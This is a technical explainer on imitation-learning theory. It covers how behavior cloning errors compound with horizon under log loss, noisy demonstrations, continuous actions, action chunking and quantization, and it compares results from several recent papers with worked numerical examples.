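With unlimited data, the remaining gap is at most of order R·C times the smallest D² for a deterministic expert, and R times the square root of the product of C and the smallest D² for a stochastic expert, where C is the approximation factor.

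In the example, behavior cloning wrongly picks the ice policy. A run adds an average of 0.01 × 100 × log 10 = 2.30 to the log loss of the dry-road policy, but only 2.00 to that of the ice policy. The dry-road policy's log loss increases at every step of an icy run, even though one mistake is enough to ruin the run. The ice policy's squared Hellinger distance is 63 times that of the dry-road policy.

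If the horizon doubles to 200, ice becomes half as common, and the ice policy's error rate halves, then the two log losses stay the same and the ratio doubles to 126.

For any finite class, the same work proves that log loss has an approximation factor of at most order H·log W/δ, where W is the largest ratio of the expert's probability of taking an action to the probability under a policy in the class (10 in the example). Without a bound on W, there is no finite factor. If the dry-road policy never took the expert's action on ice, a single icy demonstration would make its log loss infinite.

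The 1/δ dependence is also real. Suppose only 1 run in 10,000 is icy and the learner has 100 demonstrations. With probability 1%, at least one of them is icy. A single icy run adds 230 to the dry-road policy's log loss, while the other 99 runs together add 200 to the ice policy's. So in 1% of datasets behavior cloning picks the ice policy, which fails in most runs, even though the class contains the dry-road policy, which almost never fails.

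### Other estimators and their costs

An estimator that limits the influence of each run avoids the factor of H. The ρ-estimator, developed by the statisticians Baraud and Birgé, compares policies in pairs. If a policy gives the recorded actions of a run the total probability p and its rival gives them q, the run counts

(√q − √p) / (√q + √p)

against the policy, a number between −1 and 1. The estimator picks the policy whose total against its strongest rival is smallest. In the example, an icy run counts 1 against the dry-road policy and a dry run counts 0.47 in its favour. The average is 0.45 in its favour, so the estimator picks it. For every finite class and every environment, this method has a constant approximation factor and needs no more demonstrations, up to constants, than log loss does under realizability.

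Training a neural network with the ρ-estimator would require searching over pairs of policies, with a product of H ratios inside the objective. But the estimator is practical for choosing from a short list of candidates, which is enough to remove the 1/δ from the log-loss bound. For 95% confidence, the learner splits the data into about eight parts, trains one policy with log loss on each of four parts, and uses the ρ-estimator on the remaining data to choose among the four policies. The factor is then of order H·log W.

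A learner that also sees the expert's action probabilities, as when a large language model trains a small one, can mix a little of the expert's probability into the policy's at each step. This replaces log W with log(HN) but leaves the factor H. Adding the expert's and the policy's probabilities of the whole run before taking the logarithm gives a constant factor for any finite class. An icy run then counts at most log 2, or 0.69, against the dry-road policy instead of 230. No efficient way to do this second kind of mixing is known, even for simple linear models.

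The table shows the scope of each result in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Autoregressive linear models are the linear policies with d shared weights described earlier, applied to tokens.

| Method or limit | Approximation factor | Proved for |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-estimator | Constant | Any finite class |
| Log loss | H·log W/δ | Any finite class with probability ratios up to W |
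| Log loss with selection among candidates | H·log W | The same classes |
| Any method that fits one step at a time | At least order H | One constructed class with separate rules at each step |
| Any polynomial-time method | More than e^((log H)^(1−c)), for every constant c > 0 | Autoregressive linear models with two tokens and d ≥ H, under a cryptographic assumption |
| Fitting blocks of K tokens | H/K | Autoregressive linear models with two tokens |

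The lower bound for methods that fit one step at a time holds even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, as long as it must choose each step's rule from the class before looking at later steps. It therefore covers some interactive methods too. But the best policy in the constructed class has a squared Hellinger distance of 2⁻ᴴ from the expert. At H = 100 this is about 10⁻³⁰, and multiplying it by 100 makes no practical difference. The theorem rules out a better general factor, but it doesn't show a case where these methods do visible harm. For log loss the harm can be large, as in the road example.

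The computational limit assumes that learning parities with noise is hard, as some cryptographic schemes do. It rules out only factors that grow more slowly than any power of H, so an efficient method with a factor of √H could still exist. Fitting blocks of K tokens already gives a factor of H/K in polynomial time for any constant K, though the polynomial's degree grows with K. The limit doesn't apply to learners with access to the expert's probabilities.

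### Failure with a single decision

These guarantees compare distributions and ignore the reward. A student that writes longer solutions than its teacher can get the same score even though its distribution is far from the teacher's. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured this for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a much smaller model trained on its outputs. On two years of the AIME mathematics competition, the total variation distance between the two models' distributions of response length alone was 0.30. A bound based on that distance would allow an accuracy gap of at least 30 percentage points, but the measured gap was 5.5 points.

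Zhang and colleagues treat a complete response as one action, so H = 1 and errors can't compound. They prove that misspecification can still defeat offline learning. Let C_E be the largest ratio between the probability that the best student policy gives to a response and the probability that the expert gives to it. For any value of C_E and any offline algorithm, there is a problem in which the expert and the best student both score perfectly, but the learner falls short by at least the order of

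min(1, C_E·log|Π|/N).

In the hard example, the expert usually answers with a shortcut that no student policy can produce. With probability 1/C_E, it instead gives the one correct answer the student can produce. The student has two possible answers to each prompt and must guess if no demonstration shows which is correct.

With 50 prompts, 49 of them rare, the calculation is the same as for the road with 49 rare conditions, except that only one in every C_E demonstrations is informative. For C_E = 100, reducing the gap to 10% of the reward therefore requires about 9,000 demonstrations instead of 90.

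The ρ-estimator's constant-factor guarantee is relative to the squared Hellinger distance between the expert and the best student. That distance is 1.8 here, close to the maximum of 2, so the guarantee allows any performance gap.

### When scores from the expert help

On-policy distillation is an interactive way to train a language model. The student writes a response, and the teacher supplies the probability it assigns to each token of that response. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the learner maximizes the average of a score f(p), where p is the expert's probability for the learner's own response. The score is usually log p, together with a term that favours varied responses.

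To see when a high score implies a high reward, split the score for response y to prompt x into three parts:

f(p) = α·r(x,y) + h(x,y) + b(x).

Here r is the reward, b depends only on the prompt, and h contains every other preference of the expert, such as one for short answers. Suppose a policy's average score is within ε of the best in the class. Suppose also that no such policy exceeds the best student policy in its average h by more than δ. Subtracting the two average scores cancels b, and what remains shows that the learner's average reward is within

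(ε + δ)/α

of the best student's. So interaction works if the expert's other preferences are weak, or if the student's limitations keep it from acting on them.

How much a student loses when it cannot represent the expert depends on the kind of misfit. Suppose the expert picks points in the plane scattered around (−2, 2), and a point earns a reward if its second coordinate is not negative. One student can only centre its points where the first coordinate is 0. Its closest match to the expert is centred at (0, 2) and earns the reward 97.7% of the time. Another student can only use centres with equal coordinates. Its closest match is centred at (0, 0) and earns the reward half the time, although a centre further up the diagonal would do much better.

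In the hard example for offline learning, one query identifies the correct answer to a prompt, because the expert's probability is 1/C_E for the correct answer that the student can produce and 0 for the wrong one. By the missing-mass argument, about 92 queries are therefore enough for a gap of 10%, whatever the value of C_E.

This advantage comes from seeing exact probabilities. With H = 1, the learner's actions don't affect which prompts it sees, so a learner that could only query the expert for responses would get the same data as an offline learner. The general guarantee has its own coverage requirement, which is that the student's starting model must give enough probability to the responses of the best student policy. This is more plausible than requiring it to cover the responses of a very different expert.

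The condition on h also involves the reward, which the learner never sees. Zhang and colleagues estimated the resulting bound after training, using the true rewards. They distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The first teacher raised the student's average AIME accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, and the second raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound was smaller for the first teacher. Because the estimate used checkpoints from the same training runs, it explains the difference afterward but doesn't predict which teacher will work.

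### Language models that can represent their teacher

If the advantage of interaction comes from misspecification, that advantage should vanish when the student can represent the expert. Zhang and colleagues tested this by improving a base model with reinforcement learning, then training the original base model to imitate the improved version. Both models have the same architecture, so the student can represent the expert.

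The experiments used three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and DeepScaleR is a set of 40,000 harder ones. The base models had 1.5 to about 3 billion parameters. On all three tasks, supervised fine-tuning, which is behavior cloning on text, matched the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train.

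Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with data from other sources. The Countdown data were ready-made solutions, and the GSM8K data were responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the problems. The student fell well short of that. It also lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with at most half a point when it learned from the improved version of itself.

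The results for representable teachers agree with the theory for log loss under realizability. The contrast with other sources is harder to interpret, because a model improved by reinforcement learning may also write much like its base model, which could make its demonstrations easier to learn for reasons other than representability. The three-task comparison doesn't include on-policy distillation from the outside sources, so it can't show that interaction would have closed the gap.

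### Demonstrations with random mistakes

In those experiments, the student had to match the teacher that produced the data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (June 2026) studies a harder problem, in which the learner sees only noisy demonstrations but has to match the clean expert. At each step, the demonstrator takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution.

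If the learner knows η and the noise distribution, it can correct for the noise by adding the same noise to every candidate policy before computing the log loss. The noisy version of the chosen policy then approaches the noisy expert at the usual rate of log|Π|/N. But two policies whose noisy versions are almost indistinguishable can be very different without the noise.

Suppose the quiz that ends with the first wrong answer has 100 rounds, a single prize for a correct answer in the last round, and a final question that never appears earlier. Noise corrupts each answer independently with probability η and always makes it wrong. The clean expert always wins, but only a fraction (1−η)⁹⁹ of the noisy demonstrations reach round 100. At η = 0.2 this is 1 in 3.9 billion. Every offline learner must guess the last answer until it sees such a run, even if it uses one rule for all rounds. Demonstrations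 end early because the corrupted answers are carried out. If the noise had affected only the recorded labels, every demonstration would have reached the last round.

The formal theorem bounds the clean squared Hellinger distance by the noisy one multiplied by order

(1 + ηκ)·(1−η)^−(H+2).

The coefficient κ limits how often noise produces actions that the policies themselves rarely take, and it equals 1 for deterministic policies. The proof works backwards from the last step. A difference that appears only later shrinks by a factor of 1−η at each earlier step, and comparing noisy actions at a single step introduces a factor of (1−η)². Since H − 1 steps precede the last one, the same induction in fact gives the exponent H + 1, which agrees with the published lower bound. At η = 0.2, this changes the bound by a factor of only 1.25.

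The table applies the stated exponent to the recurring example, with a deterministic expert and one rule for all steps. Without noise, this case takes about 350 demonstrations. The table sets constants and the factor 1 + ηκ to one.

| Share of corrupted actions, η | (1−η)^−102 | Demonstrations for a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 970 |
| 0.05 | 190 | 65,000 |
| 0.1 | 46,000 | 16 million |
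| 0.2 | 7.7 billion | 2.7 trillion |

Noise is therefore harmless when η is well below 1/H, because most runs then contain no mistake. Stochastic policies can be harder to learn, because noise can hide rare actions. For example, one policy might never brake while another brakes with small probability p. If the noise chooses between braking and coasting by a coin toss, the squared Hellinger distance between the noisy policies shrinks like p², while the distance between the clean policies shrinks like p. Without a limit on κ, the guaranteed bound on the clean squared distance therefore falls like 1/√N instead of 1/N.

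### Asking a noisy expert about the learner's own runs

An interactive learner can ask the same noisy expert for actions without carrying them out, so a wrong action corrupts one label but doesn't affect the rest of the run. In the quiz, the learner can learn the early answers by asking the expert repeatedly, then reach the last round by itself and ask the expert about that round.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* proves that the clean squared Hellinger distance is at most of order

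(1 + ηκ)/(1−η)²

times the distance between the noisy expert's answers and the learner's noisy answers on the learner's own runs. At η = 0.2 and κ = 1 this factor is 1.9 for any horizon.

Its algorithm NAIL resembles the log-loss version of DAgger, but it runs a weighted mixture of whole policies and sets the weights by how probable each policy's noisy version made the expert's answers. For any expert and any known noise, the expected squared Hellinger distance after n runs is at most of order

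H/(1−η) · √(log|Π|/n).

The number of runs required to reach a distance of ε is thus of order H²·log|Π|/((1−η)²·ε²), while the known lower bound grows with H instead of H². Although this rate is polynomial, it still gives about 54 million runs in the recurring example with η = 0.2. A second algorithm removes the dependence on H when κ is bounded, but its requirements grow in proportion to the number of policies, which is 2⁵⁰ in this example.

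A deterministic expert allows a much better guarantee, even if the learner knows neither η nor the noise distribution. Let m be the largest probability that the noise gives to any one action. The expert names the intended action with probability at least 1 − η and any particular wrong one with probability at most ηm. As long as η(1 + m) < 1, the intended action is the most common answer. An algorithm called NAILGUN, which always takes the most probable action of its current mixture, then has an expected squared Hellinger distance of order

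log|Π| / ((1 − η(1+m))²·n),

where η is a known upper limit on the noise. With two actions, uniform noise and η = 0.2, the recurring example takes about 710 runs, each with 100 answers. The condition on m is necessary in some form. If noise always produced the same wrong action half the time, nobody could tell from the answers which action the expert intended.

### Tests with noisy teachers

The experiments in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* use a practical version of NAIL, trained by gradient descent. It differs from standard on-policy distillation by always taking the student's most probable token instead of sampling from the student's probabilities. If the student has learned to imitate a teacher that is right 80% of the time, sampling reproduces the teacher's mistakes, but the most probable token is still the right one.

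Both methods have a forward and a reverse form. In the forward form, the teacher generates a next token and the student learns to predict it. In the reverse form, the student generates a token and learns from the probability the teacher assigns to it.

One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running sum. In the noisy condition, the teacher replaced a correct sum with a random digit 20% of the time, and after any error, all its later digits were random. As a result, only about 0.3% of complete demonstrations had no errors.

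Without noise, behavior cloning learned fastest. With noise, both forms of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while behavior cloning and both forms of standard distillation had learned nothing after more than a million interactions. In further tests, with lengths from 3 to 31 numbers and noise from 0 to 20%, NAIL remained stable in almost every setting. Behavior cloning failed when the runs were long and noisy, though a little noise sometimes helped it.

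The noise rule also puts standard distillation at a disadvantage, because the teacher's answers become random after an error in the student's own text, even in the condition without noise. The forward form of standard distillation stayed near chance in that condition too. These results show the value of error-free runs when an early mistake makes all later advice useless, which is a harsher kind of noise than the theorems assume.

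The other task was GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student that began at 9% accuracy. The clean teacher, sampled at temperature 1, solved 60% of the test problems. The noisy teacher was the same model sampled at temperature 4, which makes unlikely tokens far more probable, and it solved none.

With the clean teacher, every interactive method did much better than behavior cloning, and the forward versions reached about 40%. Misspecification may explain the interactive methods' advantage, since the student is much smaller than its teacher. With the noisy teacher, behavior cloning and standard distillation failed, but the reverse form of NAIL improved on the student's starting accuracy. According to the appendix, the forward form did too, although the main text describes only the reverse form as effective.

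A teacher that solves no problems can still help because raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the token probabilities. The best next token remains the most probable one, even though a long sample almost always contains a mistake. The theorems model noise by mixing in a fixed distribution, which is different from raising the temperature, so the result supports their reasoning but doesn't test their rates.

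## Continuous actions, where errors can grow exponentially with the horizon

When actions are real numbers, such as a brake pressure or a steering angle, the performance gap can exceed the learner's error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen when a deterministic expert gives flawless demonstrations, in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. The linear and quadratic bounds for discrete actions don't rule this out, because they depend on how often the learner's action exactly matches the expert's, which almost never happens when actions are real numbers.

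### Why the discrete guarantees become empty

Suppose the driver in the car task sets a brake pressure between 0 and 1, and the distance is also a real number. A learner that brakes at 0.501 where the expert brakes at 0.500 drives almost identically. But the two disagree in every run, as in the Walker2d experiment, so the total variation and squared Hellinger distances between their trajectories are at their maximum. The earlier bounds therefore allow the learner to lose all the reward.

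When actions are continuous, more data don't necessarily reduce the 0-1 error. Simchowitz and colleagues consider an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose output never changes by more than its input does. With N recorded points, a learner can estimate the function to within about 1/N. But between the points the true value could still be any of infinitely many numbers, so the learner is exactly right with probability zero and its 0-1 error stays at 1 however large N is.

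The bound for finite classes still holds, but most robot policies have real-valued weights and so belong to infinite classes. The finite grid used earlier to approximate such classes doesn't work here, because two deterministic policies with real-valued actions are close in distribution only if they agree almost everywhere.

A learner can make the distance between its actions and the expert's small. Below, "training error" means this distance in the states the expert visits, averaged over runs and summed over the steps of a run. (Simchowitz and colleagues take the root mean square at each step.) An engineer can estimate it from held-out demonstrations. The size of the performance gap it causes depends on the system.

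### Stable and unstable systems

The system evolves as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where x_t is the state and u_t is the action at step t. The starting state is random and everything else is deterministic. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1 that changes by no more than the state and action do, so a small deviation changes the cost of that step only slightly. The performance gap is the learner's expected total cost minus the expert's.

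In a one-dimensional example, x is the number of metres by which the car misses its intended distance, and x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t. The expert starts at x = 0 and always chooses u = 0.

| Deviation after 100 steps, in metres | a = 0.9 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From a starting error of 0.01 | 0.0000003 | 138 |
| From an action error of 0.01 at every step | 0.1 | 1,378 |

The system with a = 0.9 is exponentially stable. In general, this means that two runs with states x and x′ and actions u and u′ satisfy

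‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cλᵗ·‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ_{k≤t} Cλ^(t−k)·‖u_k − u′_k‖

for some constants C ≥ 1 and λ < 1, so the effect of any difference fades by a factor λ per step. A system is open-loop stable if this holds for actions fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable under a policy if it still holds when the policy reacts to the state and u stands for disturbances added to its actions.

If the true system is stable under the learner's own policy, compounding is harmless. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the gap is then at most

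(2 + L)·C/(1 − λ) × training error,

where L limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state. For C = 1, λ = 0.9 and L = 1, the multiplier is 30 at any horizon.

A learner can create instability even when it copies a stable expert in a stable system. Suppose the next state is 0.9x + u and the learner chooses u = 0.2x. On the expert's path x is always 0, so the learner's action is correct and its training error is zero. But after any disturbance, its reaction makes the deviation grow by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per step. A cautious learner would choose u = 0 here, so this example doesn't prove a lower bound. To prove one, Simchowitz and colleagues use a pair of systems in which no smooth reaction is safe.

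### Two systems and one set of recordings

Their pair has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and an action with two components. With one choice of numbers, the systems are:

- **System 1:** the next x is 1.25x + 0.375y + u₁, and the next y is −0.375x + 0.5y + u₂.
- **System 2:** the next x is −0.9375x + 0.375y + u₁, and the next y is 0.5y + u₂.

Each system has its own expert, and the two experts differ only in how they react when x is not zero. The recorded runs start at x = 0 with various values of y. Both experts then choose u₁ = −0.375y and u₂ = 0, which keeps x at zero and halves y at every step, so the recordings are identical in the two systems.

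Both systems are stable without any action. In system 1, x would grow by itself, but a positive x lowers y, which in turn lowers x. Copying the expert removes this feedback, because the expert's action cancels the effect of y on x.

Near zero, any smooth policy is approximately linear, so a learner that copies the recordings chooses u₁ = g·x − 0.375y for some number g. At each step this multiplies x by 1.25 + g in system 1 and by −0.9375 + g in system 2. System 1 is stable only if g is between −2.25 and −0.25, and system 2 only if g is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges don't overlap. The best compromise, g ≈ −0.156, makes a deviation grow by about 9% per step in both systems, or by a factor of 7,800 in 100 steps. The expert for system 1 uses g = −1.25, which removes a deviation in one step in system 1 but more than doubles it at every step in system 2.

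The construction must also make the learner commit a first error. If the whole task were linear, a few demonstrations would determine the expert's actions on the recorded paths exactly. Half the runs therefore start in a separate region, where the expert's first action depends on a complicated smooth function. From N demonstrations, a learner can determine that function only to within order ε_N = N^(−s/k), where s measures the function's smoothness and k is its number of inputs. This error leaves x slightly off zero, and the learner's own reactions to the deviation then amplify it.

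The theorem covers "simple" policies, which use only the current state, have a smooth average action, and add random noise, if any, that doesn't depend on the state. Some algorithm achieves a training error of order ε_N on every system in the family. But for every algorithm that returns simple policies, there is a system in the family where the gap is at least of order

min( 1.05ᴴ·ε_N, 1/(ML²) ),

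where L and M limit the policy's slope and curvature. The cap reflects another way out for the learner, which is to deviate from the expert on the recorded line and accept the resulting imitation error.

With s = k, constants set to one and ML² = 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires about 1,300 demonstrations for H = 100, 170,000 for H = 200 and 3 billion for H = 400. The same calculation gives no minimum for the recurring example, because its target gap is 10 points and the lower bound never exceeds 1. The theorem therefore concerns tasks that need high precision.

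Within that range, the result applies to many algorithms, including behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation without practice runs, because the proof doesn't depend on how the learner uses the demonstrations. It holds even if the learner is given the cost function, since the cost is the same for every system in the family. But the dynamics must be unknown, because a learner given the dynamics could restrict its search to policies that stabilize the system.

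### When the system itself is unstable

Some systems are stable only because the expert controls them, like a bicycle. For these, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

min( 2ᴴ·ε_N, 1 )

for every offline method, including methods that return random, abruptly changing or history-dependent policies. For H = 100, the factor 2ᴴ is about 10³⁰. No realistic number of ordinary demonstrations can compensate for that.

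The proof needs a state with at least 8·ln(2H) dimensions, or 43 for H = 100. In one dimension the learner has ways out. Suppose the next x is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. Any smooth deterministic policy fails in one of the two cases, but three other kinds of policy keep x under control:

- The learner alternates between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x. One of these cancels the deviation exactly, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to at most 0.022 before it vanishes.
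- The learner tosses a coin at each step to choose between the same two actions. The probability that a deviation survives t steps is 2⁻ᵗ, though a surviving deviation has grown by a factor of 2.2ᵗ. Since no step can cost more than 1, the average cost of a starting deviation of 0.01 stays below 0.02 per step.
- The learner picks the sign according to the size of x, with the sign switching on ever smaller intervals around zero.

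Each of these policies breaks one of the conditions for being simple. Simchowitz and colleagues show that all three also work on their stable pair of systems, so extending the 1.05ᴴ bound to all policies would require a different construction. For a broad class of smooth random policies, they prove the weaker result that the error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly than ε_N as data accumulate. For this result, they use a cost measure that gives more weight to rare, large failures.

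They also trained several kinds of policy on a four-dimensional version of the stable construction, with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. With ordinary behavior cloning using squared error, errors compounded strongly, and the deviation in actual runs increased during training even as held-out loss fell. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. Letting them execute four or eight actions at a time improved them further and avoided exponential error growth. Random actions led to less deviation than any learned policy, because the effects of each random action fade and the actions never respond to the state. The experiment confirms the mechanism in a system designed to exhibit it, but it can't show how common such systems are.

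### Executing several actions at a time

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one state and carry out several of them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that action chunking removes the exponential growth in error when the system is open-loop stable.

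Executing actions in chunks can stabilize the learner with the harmful reaction u = 0.2x. Suppose its internal model wrongly predicts that deviations will halve at every step. Starting from a deviation of 1, it plans the actions 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. In the true system, where a = 0.9, the deviation becomes 1.1, 1.09, 1.03 and 0.95. If the learner replans at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of about 13,800 in 100 steps. If it executes all four planned actions before replanning, the deviation shrinks to 0.3 of its original size over the same period. The learner then reacts to the actual deviation only once per chunk, and its later planned actions are small enough that the system's own stability reduces the deviation.

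In general, the chunk must be long enough for the effect of one replanning to fade. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and policy. Measured as a sum of squared distances, the error over a whole run is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, at any horizon. The learner's policy must be stable in some model of the system, though not necessarily an accurate one. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action does not provide this guarantee.

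Zhang and colleagues' simulations matched the theory's prediction. On Tool Hang, a precise manipulation task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate of policies trained on 100 demonstrations. The robot arm in this task takes position commands, and a fast low-level controller moves it to each position, so the system is open-loop stable from the policy's side. Chunking ruined performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that lacks such a controller.

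Action chunking still gives a large improvement under a weaker assumption, as Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They assume only that the next state changes by no more than the current state and action do, and that the policy's actions change by no more than the state does. A deviation e then shifts the learner's action by up to e, so the next deviation can be 2e, and an error ε can grow to order 2ᴴ·ε over H steps. With chunking, the policy chooses k actions from the same observation, so together they add at most k·e. Each chunk can therefore multiply the deviation by k+1, which gives a total factor of (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 100, this is about 10³⁰ without chunking, 26 billion for k = 10 and 2,601 for k = 50. The bound assumes an error of at most ε at every position in the chunk, which is harder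 to achieve for long chunks.

The same bound holds for a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on the observation from k steps earlier. Such a policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so a shorter effective horizon can't explain the improvement. Older observations help because they contain less accumulated error.

Lazzati and colleagues compared these policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. The last column shows a policy that draws a random delay at every step.

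| Success rate (%) | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay accounts for all of the benefit on Libero-90 but only about half on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to averaging. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays, so it behaves like a group of models whose errors partly cancel.

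Besides reducing compounding errors, delays and chunks help a policy imitate human actions that depend on the past. People often pause before changing direction, for instance when they grasp a drawer handle. The scene doesn't change during the pause, so a policy given only the current image can't determine how long it has waited. On Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current observation did.

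Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tried to separate the two explanations. For a furniture assembly task, they scripted one expert that used only the two most recent observations, as the learner did, and another with hidden plans and pauses. With 100 demonstrations from the first expert, the learner did best when it executed four actions at a time, but with 200 or more it did best with a single action. With 200 demonstrations from the second expert, it still did better with longer chunks. So in this task, compounding errors determined the best chunk length only when data were scarce.

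Giving the learner a longer memory also removed most of the need for chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the second expert, policies that saw 12 to 20 past frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of runs, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that saw two frames. Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even with an expert that reacts only to the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest this was because Zhang's group used few demonstrations or kept only the expert's successful runs, but didn't test either explanation on that task.

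### Demonstrations that leave the usual path

In the construction with two systems, the learner fails because no recording shows what the expert does when x is not zero. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behavior cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states at each step are spread out in every direction and the system is stable under the expert's policy. The gap is then at most of order

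H·d²·C²/(1−λ)² × (training error + √η),

where d is the number of state dimensions and η is the probability that the expert is near the edge of the well-covered region.

The proof uses a tube of radius r around the expert's path. If the learner's action error is at most r(1−λ)/C everywhere in the tube, the learner can never leave it, because the expert-controlled system shrinks old deviations fast enough to offset new ones. With C = 1 and λ = 0.9, an action error of 0.01 keeps the car within 0.1 metres of the expert's path. Spread-out data matter because, with them, a small average error on the recordings implies a small error throughout most of the tube.

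Skilled demonstrations of a precise task tend to be concentrated, so Zhang and colleagues add random disturbances while the expert acts. If the expert chooses a brake pressure of 0.5, the car might apply 0.55, but the recording contains 0.5. The expert then responds to the deviation, so the recordings include corrections. Unlike in the noisy demonstrations of the previous section, the learner always sees the intended action.

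If half the demonstrations are disturbed and half are not, the learner's squared error over a run is at most of order H/σ² times its squared error on the demonstrations, where σ is the size of the disturbance. This holds even for systems that are unstable without the expert, provided the dynamics and policies are smooth and σ is not too large. The 2ᴴ bound doesn't apply here because it assumes ordinary demonstrations.

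The noise need not spread the states in every direction, because the learner's errors also enter through its actions and so push the state in the same directions as the noise. The directions in which errors would grow fastest are also the ones that the noise explores most. The undisturbed runs are necessary because disturbed runs drift away from the expert's normal path. Zhang and colleagues give an example of two experts that a learner could distinguish with a single undisturbed run but very probably can't with disturbed runs alone.

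On HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger, even though the expert supplied all its data in advance. Adding more noise to the expert's actions helped up to a limit, but recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit very dexterous robots.

Another approach, higher-order supervision, trains the policy on derivatives of the expert's actions as well as the actions themselves. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) bounds the deviation at time t by the policy's error on the expert's path times a factor that grows like e^(βt), where β depends on the system. The added supervision tightens the bound on the policy's error, but the exponential factor remains.

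### Rounding actions to a finite set

Robot models built on language-model architectures usually convert each action into one of a finite number of tokens, a step called quantization. The model's tokens can match the expert's exactly, so the log-loss guarantees apply again. But the robot then executes a rounded action instead of the expert's, and the rounding error can compound.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, published in March 2026, gives conditions under which the error grows only polynomially with the horizon. The first is a form of stability for random systems: if two runs experience the same random disturbances, the distance between them must be bounded in terms of the differences between their actions, with the effect of older differences fading exponentially. The second is that the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state. For example,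 the total variation distance between the action distributions at 20.0 and 20.1 metres must be at most a fixed multiple of 0.1.

For a stochastic expert, the gap is then at most of order

H·√(log|Π|/N) + H²·ε_q,

where ε_q is the average rounding error. The first term is the usual rate for stochastic experts under dense rewards. The second arises because rounding shifts the state by order ε_q, which gives the learner a probability of order ε_q at each step of drawing a different action than it would have drawn on the expert's path. There are H steps, and a different action can cost up to H points.

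In the recurring example, each term may contribute 5 points to the target gap. With log|Π| = 35, the first term requires about 14,000 demonstrations. The second, the rounding term, requires ε_q = 0.0005, or 1,000 equal bins for a brake pressure between 0 and 1. Ten bins would be enough if this term grew like H·ε_q. Finer bins can also enlarge the policy class and so raise the first term.

These bounds are compatible with the exponential one because a policy whose action probabilities change gradually with the state usually draws the same action after a small deviation as it would have without it. It therefore rarely feeds the deviation back into the system. A deterministic policy can't meet this condition unless its action is locally constant. Adding fixed-size noise to its actions would meet the condition, but the noise would then count as training error at every step.

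For deterministic experts, the analysis uses a weaker condition that ignores action differences of up to a few times ε_q. Equal bins satisfy this condition when the expert's action changes slowly enough with the state. If state deviations are at most c times the largest action difference and the expert's actions change by at most L per unit of state, this limit on how fast actions change implies L·c < 1, so a deviation can't grow as it passes from state to action and back. The bound is then of order H·log|Π|/N + H·ε_q.

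Learned quantizers can violate even the weaker condition by assigning very different tokens to two nearly equal actions. One such quantizer has an average rounding error of order ε_q on the expert's data, yet the performance gap is of order H even with unlimited data and a stable system.

The lower bounds are of order H·(1/N + ε_q) for deterministic experts and H·(1/√N + ε_q) for stochastic ones. They apply to offline methods that see only the rounded actions and fit the rule for each step without using later steps. The two errors add because even unlimited data wouldn't show which action within a bin the expert took, and even perfect precision wouldn't remove the error from having only N demonstrations.

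For stochastic experts, this leaves a factor of H between the rounding terms in the upper and lower bounds. A modified algorithm closes the gap by learning a model of the dynamics along with the policy. It simulates a whole run from the starting state and executes the resulting actions without observing the real state again, in effect using a single chunk of length H. Its rounding term is H·ε_q, and it doesn't need gradually changing probabilities. However, its statistical term also includes the logarithm of the number of candidate models, which may grow with H.
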